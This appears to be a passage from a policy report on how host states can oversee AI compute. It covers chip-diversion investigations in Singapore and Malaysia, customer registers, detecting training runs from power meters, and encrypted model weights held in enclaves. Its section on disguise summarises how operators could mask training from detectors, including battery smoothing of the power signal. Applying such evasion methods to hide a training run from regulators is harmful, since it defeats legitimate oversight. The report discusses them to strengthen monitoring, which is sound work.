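An anonymous tip led police to the three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025. In March the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and that the authorities did not know for certain whether they had stayed there.

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center, through a local company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Because the data arrived in suitcases, a carrier watching the data center's network would not have seen the transfer. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law.

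The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, has gone on for much longer. The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say that American officials noticed suspicious activity and opened the case in 2024, suspecting the company of diverting chips. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American agents inspected it with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The departments published this in response to public criticism, so their account of how alert they were deserves some caution. The dates are more reliable, because Nvidia and Singapore could contradict them.

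Singapore therefore knew of the American suspicions by June 2025 at the latest. The Singapore police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning to the country, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *What is Megaspeed* that the investigations now concern suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers.

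Malaysia, where Megaspeed has a subsidiary called SpeedMatrix, was further behind. AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, the trade ministry was still working with customs to find out whether the company had sent chips abroad. The American case was about two years old by then. The ministry was responding to allegations that someone had used SpeedMatrix to deliver restricted chips to China. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) describes the inquiry as covering chips brought into Malaysia, "if any", which suggests that officials were unsure whether the chips had ever arrived.

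Megaspeed and its customers may have some of the answers. The company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Malaysia could ask for the results, but Megaspeed is under investigation and would be paying for the census itself.

Washington's advantage came largely from Nvidia, an American company whose sales records US investigators could request. Malaysia had to rely on customs declarations and whatever SpeedMatrix chose to tell it.

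### Would a customer register help?

A host could order every operator to keep a register of its large customers and give officials a copy. India already requires cloud companies to keep customer records. A register would fill in the middle rows of the chain. It would also make lying riskier, because a false entry could be an offence under the host's law.

With it, Malaysia would have learned about the 8,000 chips at operators A and C in the Johor example without having to suspect anyone, but its total would still have been 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than the whole training run.

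In the Dutch case, the minister could have learned from a customer register that the Israeli defense ministry was renting storage in the Netherlands weeks before Microsoft announced it, though not what the files contained. Compiling a register does not require searching customers' data, so the Digital Services Act probably would not forbid it. The Netherlands would still need a law that let its officials collect the list.

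A register would have helped less in the case of the engineers with the hard drives. The entry would have named a Malaysian company with Malaysian directors, and it could have been entirely accurate. To find the Chinese employer, the data center would have had to investigate who owned the company's offshore parent. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on the real owners of risky customers. Doing this for everyone who rents a virtual machine would be too expensive, but a host state could require it only for rentals above a certain size, such as 500 chips. The company in this case rented about 300 servers, or perhaps 2,400 chips.

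The Megaspeed case is harder still because the suspect is the operator, which would fill in the register itself. Officials would need to check the register against another source, such as import papers, Nvidia's sales figures or their own count of the servers.

The rule should cover all computing done on the host's territory, wherever the contract was signed, because a customer using machines in Johor may have signed with the operator's subsidiary in another country. Resellers should have to name their own customers. Operators should all identify companies in the same way, for example by registration number and ultimate owner, or officials won't be able to match one list with another.

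With rules like these, Malaysia and Thailand could exchange their lists and calculate the total of 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP without asking the US government. That would work only if the customer had rented all three shares under names that could be traced to the same owner.

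## What power meters and other outside signals reveal

A host state can check a customer register against electricity records, which the operator doesn't keep. Most data centers buy their power from a local grid company, which owns the meter and answers to the host's regulator.

### What host states already receive

A host learns the approximate size of a site before construction begins. The developer's application for a grid connection states the most power the site may draw, and its permit applications usually list the cooling equipment and backup generators. The generators help check that power figure, because a site that must keep running through a blackout needs about as much generating capacity as its full load.

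Once the site opens, the grid company's meter typically records one average for every quarter or half hour, which is enough for billing. In many countries, a ministry responsible for AI would need a new legal power to obtain these readings because they are commercial data about a customer. Asking the companies directly would probably work less well. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) write that hyperscalers rarely disclose their loads, which they regard as business secrets, and that colocation landlords often know little about the power use of each rack or server.

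European Union governments also receive reports from data centers. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a regulation that followed in 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must file information by May 15 each year, including the site's location, floor area, electricity and water use, and data traffic. Defense sites are exempt. The public gets only national and EU totals. A site that drew 100 megawatts all year would report 876 gigawatt-hours, but officials could not tell from that figure whether the site had trained models or answered users' questions. If a training run ended in February, they would get the figure more than a year later.

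Quarter-hourly readings are more informative. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) modeled data center loads using records of 98,000 jobs on a university supercomputer and 44 million requests to Microsoft's language models. Power use for inference rose from midday into the evening and was higher on weekdays than on weekends. Queued jobs, the category that includes training, had only a weak daily pattern. A site whose load falls every night is therefore probably serving users, while one whose load stays steady day and night may be training.

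That guess is least reliable for shared sites. In the model, queued jobs filled the capacity that users left free, which evened out total power use. A host could therefore mistake a busy mixed site for a training campus. The supercomputer's jobs were also much smaller than a frontier training run.

### The rhythm of a training run

Averaging power readings over a quarter of an hour hides the most distinctive feature of training, a swing in power draw that repeats about once a second. In each step of a large run, every chip processes its share of the data at high power. The chips then exchange results so that every copy of the model changes in the same way, and they draw less power while they do so. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, with the chips' draw falling by about 30% during the exchange.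 At a 100-megawatt site devoted to one run, the load could swing by around 20 megawatts about once a second.

Chips that serve users also work in steps, but each group of servers handles its own requests and isn't synchronized with the others, and the mix of requests changes at every step. Most of the fluctuations in power draw therefore cancel out. If 10,000 servers vary independently, their total power draw varies only about 100 times as much as one server's (the square root of 10,000), compared with 10,000 times as much if they all rise and fall together.

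Vercellino and colleagues measured the power draw of servers at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States every tenth of a second. When they spread a fine-tuning job over two, four, eight and sixteen servers, the variation in power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the chips' power draw rises and falls together. Their largest job used 64 H100s, though, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

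Training also causes larger, rarer dips, for instance when the system saves a checkpoint. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a site's power can drop from nearly full load toward its idle level, about 20% to 25% of full load, and recover within seconds. A billing meter would hardly register this, because a 30-second dip of that depth lowers a quarter-hour average by less than 3%.

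### Three places for a sensor

In 2026, three research teams tested whether such differences are enough to detect training. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a meter at the site's grid connection. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the cables that feed a single chip (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Rahman and Tajdari used readings from the chip itself.

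| Study | Sensor | Material | Result without disguise | Weakest result with disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter for the whole site | Simulated five-minute power records | At least 96% of training runs detected, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows, but 87% of runs over a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 930 five-second recordings of a real chip | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% of disguised training detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
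| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% on the hardest cases |

The percentages can't be meaningfully ranked because the teams measured different things. A host would care most about the site meter, the only one of the three it could install without touching a server.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated their power records because companies treat second-by-second data from large sites as proprietary. In each simulated site, one big job took 90% of the power available for AI work, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The big job was training in half of the records and inference in the other half. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency in each piece, and looks for a rhythm that persists from one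 piece to the next. It lets the rhythm drift because real runs slow down when a chip overheats or a network link clogs. Engineers developed the technique for sonar, and physicists later used it to look for gravitational waves.

Most of the improvement in detection came from allowing for drift in the rhythm. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly regular rhythm, but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The test that allowed for drift still detected 96% of runs at the largest drift tested.

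The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second was just as bad, because a training step lasts about that long, so its highs and lows cancel out. A meter that filters out fast changes before it samples would need about 3.4 readings a second.

A 1% false-alarm rate is high for continuous use, because an innocent site tested in five-minute windows would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into one running test per site, which flagged three of 2,000 simulated innocent sites over a day.

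Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the supply current of an Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They recorded 17 openly available models during training and inference, along with 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. They tested their classifier on models kept out of its training data. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights, a quieter moment than the rest of the training step. The results barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so a cheaper probe might do. Access would cost more, because someone has to fit the probe next to the chip and make sure that nobody tampers with it, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect to require a continuous presence on site.

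A host could also check whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, without knowing what every kind of cheating looks like. Kimpson tried this with a similar probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded a chip doing its declared work (inference and idling) and had a program flag anything different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds.

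The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, there would be almost 7,000 false alarms an hour at a site with 60,000 chips, so inspectors would have to watch a small sample of chips or demand much stronger evidence before acting. A worse problem is that inspectors need an honest recording to compare against. When the recording was corrupt, the program could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on honest work, so inspectors would have no sign that anything was wrong.

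Rahman and Tajdari's method needs no new hardware. Once a second, it takes nine readings from each chip, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier wrongly labeled about 3% of innocent work as training. When they tested it on a type of data center chip it had not learned from, accuracy usually stayed above 90%. This matters to a host whose sites contain several generations of hardware.

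These methods assume that nobody can falsify the readings. That is reasonable when an operator checks its customers, who don't control the machines, but not when a host checks the operator, which does control them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current chips have no tamper-evident record of their use and that whoever administers the server can forge the counters. The two outside sensors avoid this problem as long as the operator can't interfere with them.

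### What disguise achieves and what it costs

All three teams also tried to hide training runs, as an operator might. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise against the site meter at various strengths. In 43 of 46 combinations, the detector still found training at least 95% of the time. The strongest disguise hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute windows.

A training run lasts for weeks, though, and the operator has to stay hidden the whole time. Over a full day, the running test caught 87% of the runs that used this disguise, including 44% within the first hour. Watching for longer would help little with the remaining 13%, because nearly all of them looked too much like innocent sites for the evidence to build up. Another disguise hid 55% of the windows, but within six hours the test had caught every run that used it.

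Disguise also made training less efficient. In experiments with a language model of only 30 million weights, the strongest disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality. Tuning the disguised run, as a real operator would, reduced the extra computing to 81%. The weaker disguise needed 267% more. At 93%, an eight-week run would take more than 15 weeks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate sales of nearly $200 million a month for a full 100-megawatt site, so the additional seven weeks would cost around $340 million in lost sales. That would deter most companies, but perhaps not one racing to build a much more capable model. The extra computing needed might also be different for frontier models, which are much larger than the test model.

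In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, which used measurements taken closer to the chip, disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. Their detector still caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the four disguises, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. They raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98% by adding a rule aimed at it. Because they wrote that rule after seeing the disguise, this result is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a new one.

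Rahman and Tajdari put more effort into the attack, alternately improving the disguise and the detector over five rounds. Detection fell below 90% for only five of the 20 families of disguise they ended up with. But the same two people designed the disguises and the detector, and a company with a large engineering staff and hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would presumably search harder for a disguise that works.

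### Simulated sites, look-alike loads and batteries

The main weakness of the site-meter result is that the data came from a simulation, not a real site. The training half of the simulation is based on published measurements, and the power profiles resemble what data center engineers report. The researchers constructed the inference half themselves without a similar check, although the false-alarm rate depends on it. If inference at a real site is more regular than the researchers assumed, innocent operators would set off more alarms.

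A host state is in a good position to settle this. It could ask a grid company to record power use at a few sites ten times a second for a month, including at least one site where the operator agrees to say when it is training models. Researchers are unlikely to get such recordings from the operators.

Even a perfect detector of the rhythm would raise false alarms, because training is not the only load that produces it. Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector on five loads that follow a similar cycle without training anything, including an ordinary scientific program and a power controller that switches on and off. The detector labeled at least 97% of the recordings as training. Some commercial inference could cause the same mistake, for instance when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight and its servers work in step. A site may also have permission to fine-tune models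 or train small ones, which would produce a weaker version of the same signal. An alarm is therefore a good reason to question the operator but poor evidence for a fine.

Energy storage could remove the signal altogether. Batteries or capacitors between the grid and the chips can charge during the low-power part of each step and discharge during the high-power part, so the outside meter records a flat line. An operator could have an innocent reason to install them, because the power swings strain the grid and grid companies want smaller swings.

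Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the energy storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training run to hide it. If the storage is in a separate building, a host could probably arrange this. If it is inside the server racks, the meter has to go there too, and the host loses the advantage of measuring from outside.

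### How many FLOP a megawatt can produce

Suppose the host knows that a site draws 100 megawatts and wants to estimate how soon it could pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the Johor example. That depends mostly on which chips the site uses. The middle column below assumes H100s, and the right-hand column assumes Nvidia's newer GB200 systems.

| Step | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power from the grid | 100 MW | 100 MW |
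| Left for computing equipment after dividing by an overhead of 1.2 | 83.3 MW | 83.3 MW |
| Power per chip, with its share of server and network | 1.4 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Number of chips | 59,500 | 46,300 |
| Peak speed per chip, FLOP per second | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Speed of the whole site at 35% of peak | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 56 days | 29 days |

The overhead covers cooling and electrical losses, and Mughees and colleagues give 1.1 to 1.2 as a plausible range. An H100 by itself uses up to 700 watts. Vercellino and colleagues cite a manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Networking equipment accounts for the rest of the 1.4 kilowatts.

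The 35% figure is the least certain number, because chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and the share of peak speed they achieve varies a good deal. The H100 site would need about 39 days at 50% and 79 days at 25%. The calculation for the split run in Johor used peak speed, which is the safe assumption for a regulator who wants an upper limit on computing output. At 35%, the same 12,000 chips would take about nine months instead of 100 days.

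The host can use this arithmetic to decide which sites to watch. A site with a five-megawatt connection would need about three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with H100s, so inspectors can leave it until last. The size of the grid connection is fairly reliable evidence, since nobody can run 60,000 H100s on five megawatts. An annual energy report reveals little, because the 56-day run would use about 134 gigawatt-hours, and the same site at full load all year would use enough electricity for six such runs.

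Estimating the amount of computing from energy use is much less reliable if the operator is hiding something, because the energy a chip spends on one operation varies and the operator controls many of the things that change it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham hid work on Nvidia A100 chips equal to 41% of what a chip could do at full speed, while keeping its energy use within the range for an honest run. Their theoretical upper limit was 116%, so the energy total might not rule out any amount of hidden work.

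More checks brought the upper limit down to 5.9%. To make those checks, inspectors would have to rerun the declared work on their own machines and make assumptions about what kind of work the operator might hide. They would also have to know how fast the operator's chips were running, which no available method can reliably measure. At the H100 site, 5.9% is the capacity of about 3,500 chips. This is a rough estimate because the researchers worked with individual chips and have not extended the result to a whole facility.

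A host learns more by combining the two kinds of reading. The rhythm suggests when training started and stopped, and the power level indicates the most computing an honest operator could have done in that time. If the H100 site showed the rhythm for only two weeks, the run was probably no larger than about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold.

### What the meter leaves unknown

Suppose Malaysia had a fast meter at a 100-megawatt data center in Johor and recorded a strong rhythm in the site's power use from March 3 to April 28. Officials could reasonably conclude that someone had used most of the site for one large synchronized job, probably training, and that it might have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. The meter would not show whether the result was a chatbot, a weather model or a tool for designing proteins, what data went into it, whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities, or whether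 the weights left the country afterward.

They would also not know whose model it was. A customer register could help, since perhaps only one customer rented more than 30,000 chips between those dates. The meter would also help check the register, because a month of strongly rhythmic power use would be hard to reconcile with a list of twenty small customers who all said they were running inference. A host's best use of a meter is probably to show that an operator's account is wrong, even if the meter doesn't show what actually happened.

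Power meters are least useful after training ends. When a model answers users, it draws power in much the same way whether or not it has dangerous abilities, and giving instructions for a cyberattack uses no more electricity than writing a recipe. Network taps or signed proofs from the chips might close some of these gaps, but they need far more cooperation from the operator.

### Satellites and customs records

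Most data centers are easy to find from space, and construction is visible months before a site opens. Epoch AI estimates the power of large campuses from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Thermal images can also show whether a site is running, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. But a satellite takes a snapshot and may not return for days, so it cannot track changes from second to second.

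Images matter more to a foreign government than to the host, which can send an inspector to the gate. They are most useful to a host when the grid meter misses part of a site's load, as it does where some operators run their own gas turbines on site. The host could also require a meter on the turbines, or compare the site's gas deliveries with what the operator reports.

Customs records help identify the type of chip, the most uncertain part of the FLOP estimate. An operator that replaced its H100s with GB200s could roughly double the site's output while the meter still read 100 megawatts. Import papers might reveal the change, but customs categories usually group AI servers with other computers, and a declaration may not give the chip's model. In the European Union, servers that clear customs in the Netherlands can go on to Sweden without another declaration. Even good import records don't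 track equipment after its first sale.

A host could fix part of this cheaply by requiring import forms for servers to list the model and number of chips, and by requiring operators to report whenever they replace equipment at a site of more than, say, ten megawatts. An operator could still lie in the report, but inspectors could easily expose the lie by counting servers and reading their labels, without logging in to anything.

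### Would the grid's existing equipment do?

Billing meters are far too slow to detect the rhythm. Some of the grid's other instruments are fast enough but are in the wrong place.

| Instrument | Usual rate | Fast enough for the site-meter method? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | One average every 15 or 30 minutes | No |
| Control-room telemetry | One reading every few seconds | No |
| Phasor measurement unit | Typically 25 to 60 readings a second | Yes, if it measures the site's own line |
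| New meter at the site's connection | Whatever the host specifies | Yes, with at least two readings a second |

Grid companies use phasor measurement units, which are precisely timed sensors, to detect instability. Mughees and colleagues describe an oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second that these sensors picked up in Dominion Energy's network in northern Virginia, where it lasted for months during 2022 and 2023. A later investigation traced it to a single data center campus, although several campuses drew power from the same substations. This is good evidence that grid equipment can link a fluctuation to one site, but it doesn't show that the equipment can identify training, because training steps repeat much more slowly than 14.7 times a second.

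Grid companies mostly put these sensors at large substations, where the loads of several customers mix. A 20-megawatt swing might still be visible there, but the loads of factories, trains and other data centers could hide the swings from a smaller run. The host would need a sensor on each large site's own line to get dependable results. Some training may also produce faster fluctuations than the site-meter method looks for. Mughees and colleagues describe some at 20 to 40 cycles a second, which a meter taking two readings a second could not record properly.

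A host state may be able to get better meters through grid regulation, without an AI law. In July 2026 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused more than three gigawatts of data center load to drop off the grid at once, the largest such event so far, and grid operators had to manage the resulting rise in voltage. That event gives grid regulators good reason to require fast measurement at every large data center. If the connection agreement lets the grid company share the recordings with the ministry responsible for AI, the same meters could also be used for AI oversight.

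The same concern about stability could lead regulators to require storage that smooths out swings in demand, which would hide the rhythm from the host. The host should therefore include the second meter, between the storage and the chips, in the original connection agreement. Fitting it once the site is running could mean interrupting service to customers, which would give the operator a credible reason to refuse.

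## Encrypted weights and remote operation

Officials can infer from a power meter that someone in Johor may be training a model, but to learn what the model does, they would have to query it or study its weights. Hardware now on sale can stop them from reading the weights even while the chips in front of them are running the model.

Suppose an American developer rents servers in Johor from another American company, the operator, to run a model for Malaysian users. The model has 400 billion weights, which take up about 800 gigabytes. The developer wants to prevent anyone at the site, including the operator's engineers, from copying them.

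### From an encrypted file to a working model

Companies routinely encrypt files in transit and on disk, but weights are harder to protect while the model runs, because the chips have to do arithmetic with the actual numbers. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, methods for computing on encrypted data were still too immature for AI. On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights are therefore in memory, where whoever administers the machine can read them.

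Confidential computing closes this gap. The hardware reserves a protected area, called an enclave, whose memory the server's operating system and administrators can't read. It also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to look inside a running program. The weights would reach the enclave in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights in California and puts the key, typically only 32 bytes long, on a key server there. It sends the encrypted file to Johor, where the operator stores it on ordinary disks.
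2. The operator starts an enclave. As each piece of software loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs a statement containing these fingerprints, using a private key that its manufacturer built in. This signed statement is an attestation. The enclave adds a public key that it has just generated.
4. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match software the developer approved. It then locks the weights' key with the enclave's public key, so that only that enclave can open it, and sends it to Johor.
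5. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering requests, which can also arrive and leave encrypted.

If the operator loaded altered software to copy out the weights, the fingerprints would no longer match and the key server would withhold the key. The same would happen if Malaysia ordered the operator to install such software.

The check at step 4 may involve a third company. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, uses Intel's attestation service to confirm that an enclave is genuine, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. A server in Johor might therefore need a check by Intel and a key from the developer before it could run the model.

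A matching fingerprint proves only that the software is the approved version. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that a match means little unless someone has audited that version, and that attestation signals are much less reassuring if a state forces a cloud company to install compromised software. Collusion is less likely when a separate manufacturer makes the chips, but cloud companies increasingly make their own.

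### What an official in the building would find

An official with a warrant and a helpful local manager could inspect everything in the Johor building and still learn little about the model.

| Where the official looks | Before the key arrives | While the model is running |
|---|---|---|
| Disks | An unreadable file of about 800 gigabytes | The same file, plus any logs the operator keeps there |
| Network traffic | A large encrypted download, then a short exchange with a server abroad | Encrypted requests and answers, with visible timing and volume |
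| Memory | Nothing from the model | Weights and prompts that the operator's normal tools can't read |
| Screens | Temperatures, power use, faults and perhaps an account number | Much the same |
| Local staff | People who know when the servers arrived and who installed them | People who can restart or unplug a server but have no key |

The official could copy the encrypted file onto a portable drive but could not run the model without the key. The file's size suggests how large the model is, and the network address at the other end of the key exchange may show which country the key came from.

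The enclave's software might be easier to examine than the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer, the cloud company and the users all be able to audit its source code. In their design the software contains no secrets, so Malaysia could ask to read it too and check that it doesn't save users' prompts. Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a different design, in which the developer ships the whole software package encrypted, so the host would need the developer's permission to read even the program that loads the model.

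Published research has found weaknesses in such hardware when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks among the threats its design does not cover.

### Which chips can do this in 2026

Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its AI chips with the H100, and the H200 has it too. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the Johor model would need at least ten of them, which would constantly pass data to one another. Protecting each chip separately is therefore not enough for a large model. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, added encryption on the links between chips. Its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends this protection to a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. VentureBeat calls it the first system to do so at that scale, and Nvidia lists it as in full production.

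The server's main processor also needs protection, which recent Intel and AMD processors offer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing in their clouds. Google also runs its own AI chips, called TPUs, inside a protected service for some of its products.

A chip that supports confidential computing may be running without it, because the operator or customer has to turn it on. An inspector who reads "H200" on a label therefore can't tell whether the operator's administrators have access to the weights. The host would have to ask, and could require operators to state in their permits which customers use confidential computing.

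Training is harder to protect than inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only inference, and they assume that a developer would normally train a model outside an enclave and then encrypt it. If a company trained a model in Johor this way, readable weights would exist in its systems there for weeks or months. A host with a training campus may therefore be closer to readable weights than one whose sites only run inference. That could change as developers learn to train inside protected racks, but a frontier run would require protecting many racks working together.

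### Who holds the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places to put the key server. The choice largely determines whom a host state would have to order to decrypt the weights. The last column of the table below is an inference from their design.

| Location of the key server | Who could release the key | Whom a host could usefully order |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own key service, in the developer's account | Whoever controls the developer's account, and possibly the operator | The developer, and perhaps the operator |
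| A server that the developer runs, often in another country | The developer | The developer, if it has staff, property or enough customers in the host state |
| Inside the enclave | No person, if the design works | Possibly nobody |

The operator's key service is the most convenient option, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over the developer's account could get access to the weights with a simple policy edit. The developer can remove that risk by using its own key server, but it has to build the server securely and make it work over the internet.

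RAND, an American research organization, recommends generating the key inside the enclave for models whose theft, including by governments, would be especially dangerous. Even the developer might then have no readable copy of its own model to hand over if a court jailed its executives.

Holding the key also gives the developer some control over whether the model keeps running. A model in an enclave can keep working after the key arrives, but the server usually has to request the key again whenever it restarts. If the developer stops approving requests from Johor, the model will stop running there as machines restart for repairs and updates. For the riskiest models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline until someone needs it, which would make each restart depend on a decision in California.

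### What the operator can do from abroad

Encryption limits who can read the weights, but the control plane still determines who can use the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the control plane can also change the security rules, and S&P Global considers it the part of a data center that matters most for sovereignty. The table compares an engineer in Seattle who has control-plane rights with a technician at the site in Johor.

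| Task | Engineer in Seattle | Technician in Johor |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a customer | Can disable the account within seconds | Can unplug servers, but may not know which ones the customer is using |
| Restore a customer whom the operator has cut off | Can do it | Can't |
| Move a job to another country | Can restart it there from a saved copy | Can't, and may not notice the move |
| Wipe stored data | Can delete the operator's encryption keys, which makes every copy on the disks unreadable | Can destroy the disks in the building |
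| Read weights inside an enclave | Can't with normal tools | Can't with normal tools |
| Replace a failed chip or cable | Can't | Can do it |

Nvidia notes that under confidential computing, the company running the machines can still stop a job by switching them off, blocking the network or refusing to start the enclave. Some operators also restrict their own engineers' access. Amazon, for example, built Nitro, the system that runs its virtual machines, to keep its staff out of customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that outsiders find it hard to check such restrictions, though a third party has reviewed Amazon's.

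Remote wiping is a particular problem when the host is investigating the operator. If Malaysia gave notice of an inspection, an engineer abroad could delete the logs before officials arrived. A court could punish the company for destroying evidence, but only if officials could show that the logs had existed. Requiring operators to regularly copy scheduler and access logs to storage controlled by a Malaysian company would be safer. Operators would object that the logs reveal customers' business, and the host would have to protect the copies.

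### Can a host order the encryption opened?

Several countries have laws that compel decryption. India's Information Technology Act lets the government order people in charge of a computer system to help decrypt information, with up to seven years in prison for refusing. British law lets the authorities require a person to hand over a key. Both laws are of little use when a developer's model runs in an enclave, because the operator may never have had the key.

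A host could instead require companies to keep the ability to unlock data in advance, as the United Kingdom did with Apple. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue technical capability notices, secret orders that require a company to be able to assist investigations. In January 2025 the government gave Apple a notice that reportedly concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The setting keeps the keys to a user's backups, photos and notes on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even when it receives a warrant. The notice would have covered iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to a court filing described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

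On February 21, 2025, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. Apple now holds the keys to ten categories of their data, including backups and photos, so the police can obtain that data with a warrant. iMessage messages and 15 other categories, such as health data, remain end-to-end encrypted. Apple says it has never built a backdoor into any product and never will. It can't switch the setting off for British users who already had it, and says they will have to do so themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple had set no deadline for this as of November 19, 2026.

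The American government objected to the order, and President Trump compared it to something one hears about in China. Britain dropped the first notice after months of negotiations with Washington and then issued another covering only Apple's British customers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge in October 2025. Liberty (2026), a civil rights group with its own case against the notices, announced in August 2026 that Apple had filed a second complaint.

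That dispute is still open. On November 19, 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that officials had refused to acknowledge the notice for almost two years. The tribunal did not publish it or decide whether it was lawful. At a hearing expected in the first half of 2027, the tribunal must consider whether the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with people's rights more than its purpose requires. The government argues that Apple has helped investigators for years and that the notice only requires it to remain able to.

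Britain seems to have gained a lot, since the police can now get data from new users that Apple would otherwise have been unable to read. But Apple apparently made this possible by withdrawing a product rather than breaking its encryption. American pressure also appears to have narrowed the order from the whole world to one country. As with the Canadian order to OVHcloud, the government's leverage came from the company's local customers, not from servers in the country.

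An AI developer that received a similar order for its weights would find it harder than Apple to claim it couldn't comply, because it usually holds the key to its own model. But it could leave the country more easily. When Apple withdrew its end-to-end encryption setting in Britain, British users' files stayed in iCloud, where Apple could read new users' backups. A developer could delete its encrypted copy in Johor and serve Malaysian users from Singapore. Malaysia would then lose the inference work without getting the weights.

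### Whose keys a sovereign cloud provides

Cloud companies tell AI developers that nobody at a foreign site will be able to read their weights, and they tell host governments that "sovereign" products will put them in control. Both promises can be true because the sovereign products give customers the keys to their own data, while the developer keeps the key to its model.

Nvidia explicitly describes this division in its guidance for running closed models on a customer's premises. A ministry could own the building and the servers, decide which documents go into the model and control the logs, while the developer kept exclusive control of the weights. Nvidia presents this as better than two older arrangements, a cloud service that protects the developer's model and a downloadable model that protects the customer's data. Nvidia considers only the developer and the customer in this comparison,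 so a government that wants to inspect the model as its regulator has no role.

According to Meinhardt and colleagues, Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and withdraw them at any time. This protects stored files well, but S&P Global cautions that a legal order could still require a provider to keep the service running while giving a government access to the decrypted data. S&P Global considers confidential computing a more complete solution, though more complex and not available everywhere.

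The table below compares five ways for a host government to use AI. Its entries are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Who can read the government's data while the model uses it | Who can read the weights | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an ordinary American cloud service | The American company | The developer, and usually the operator | The developer or operator |
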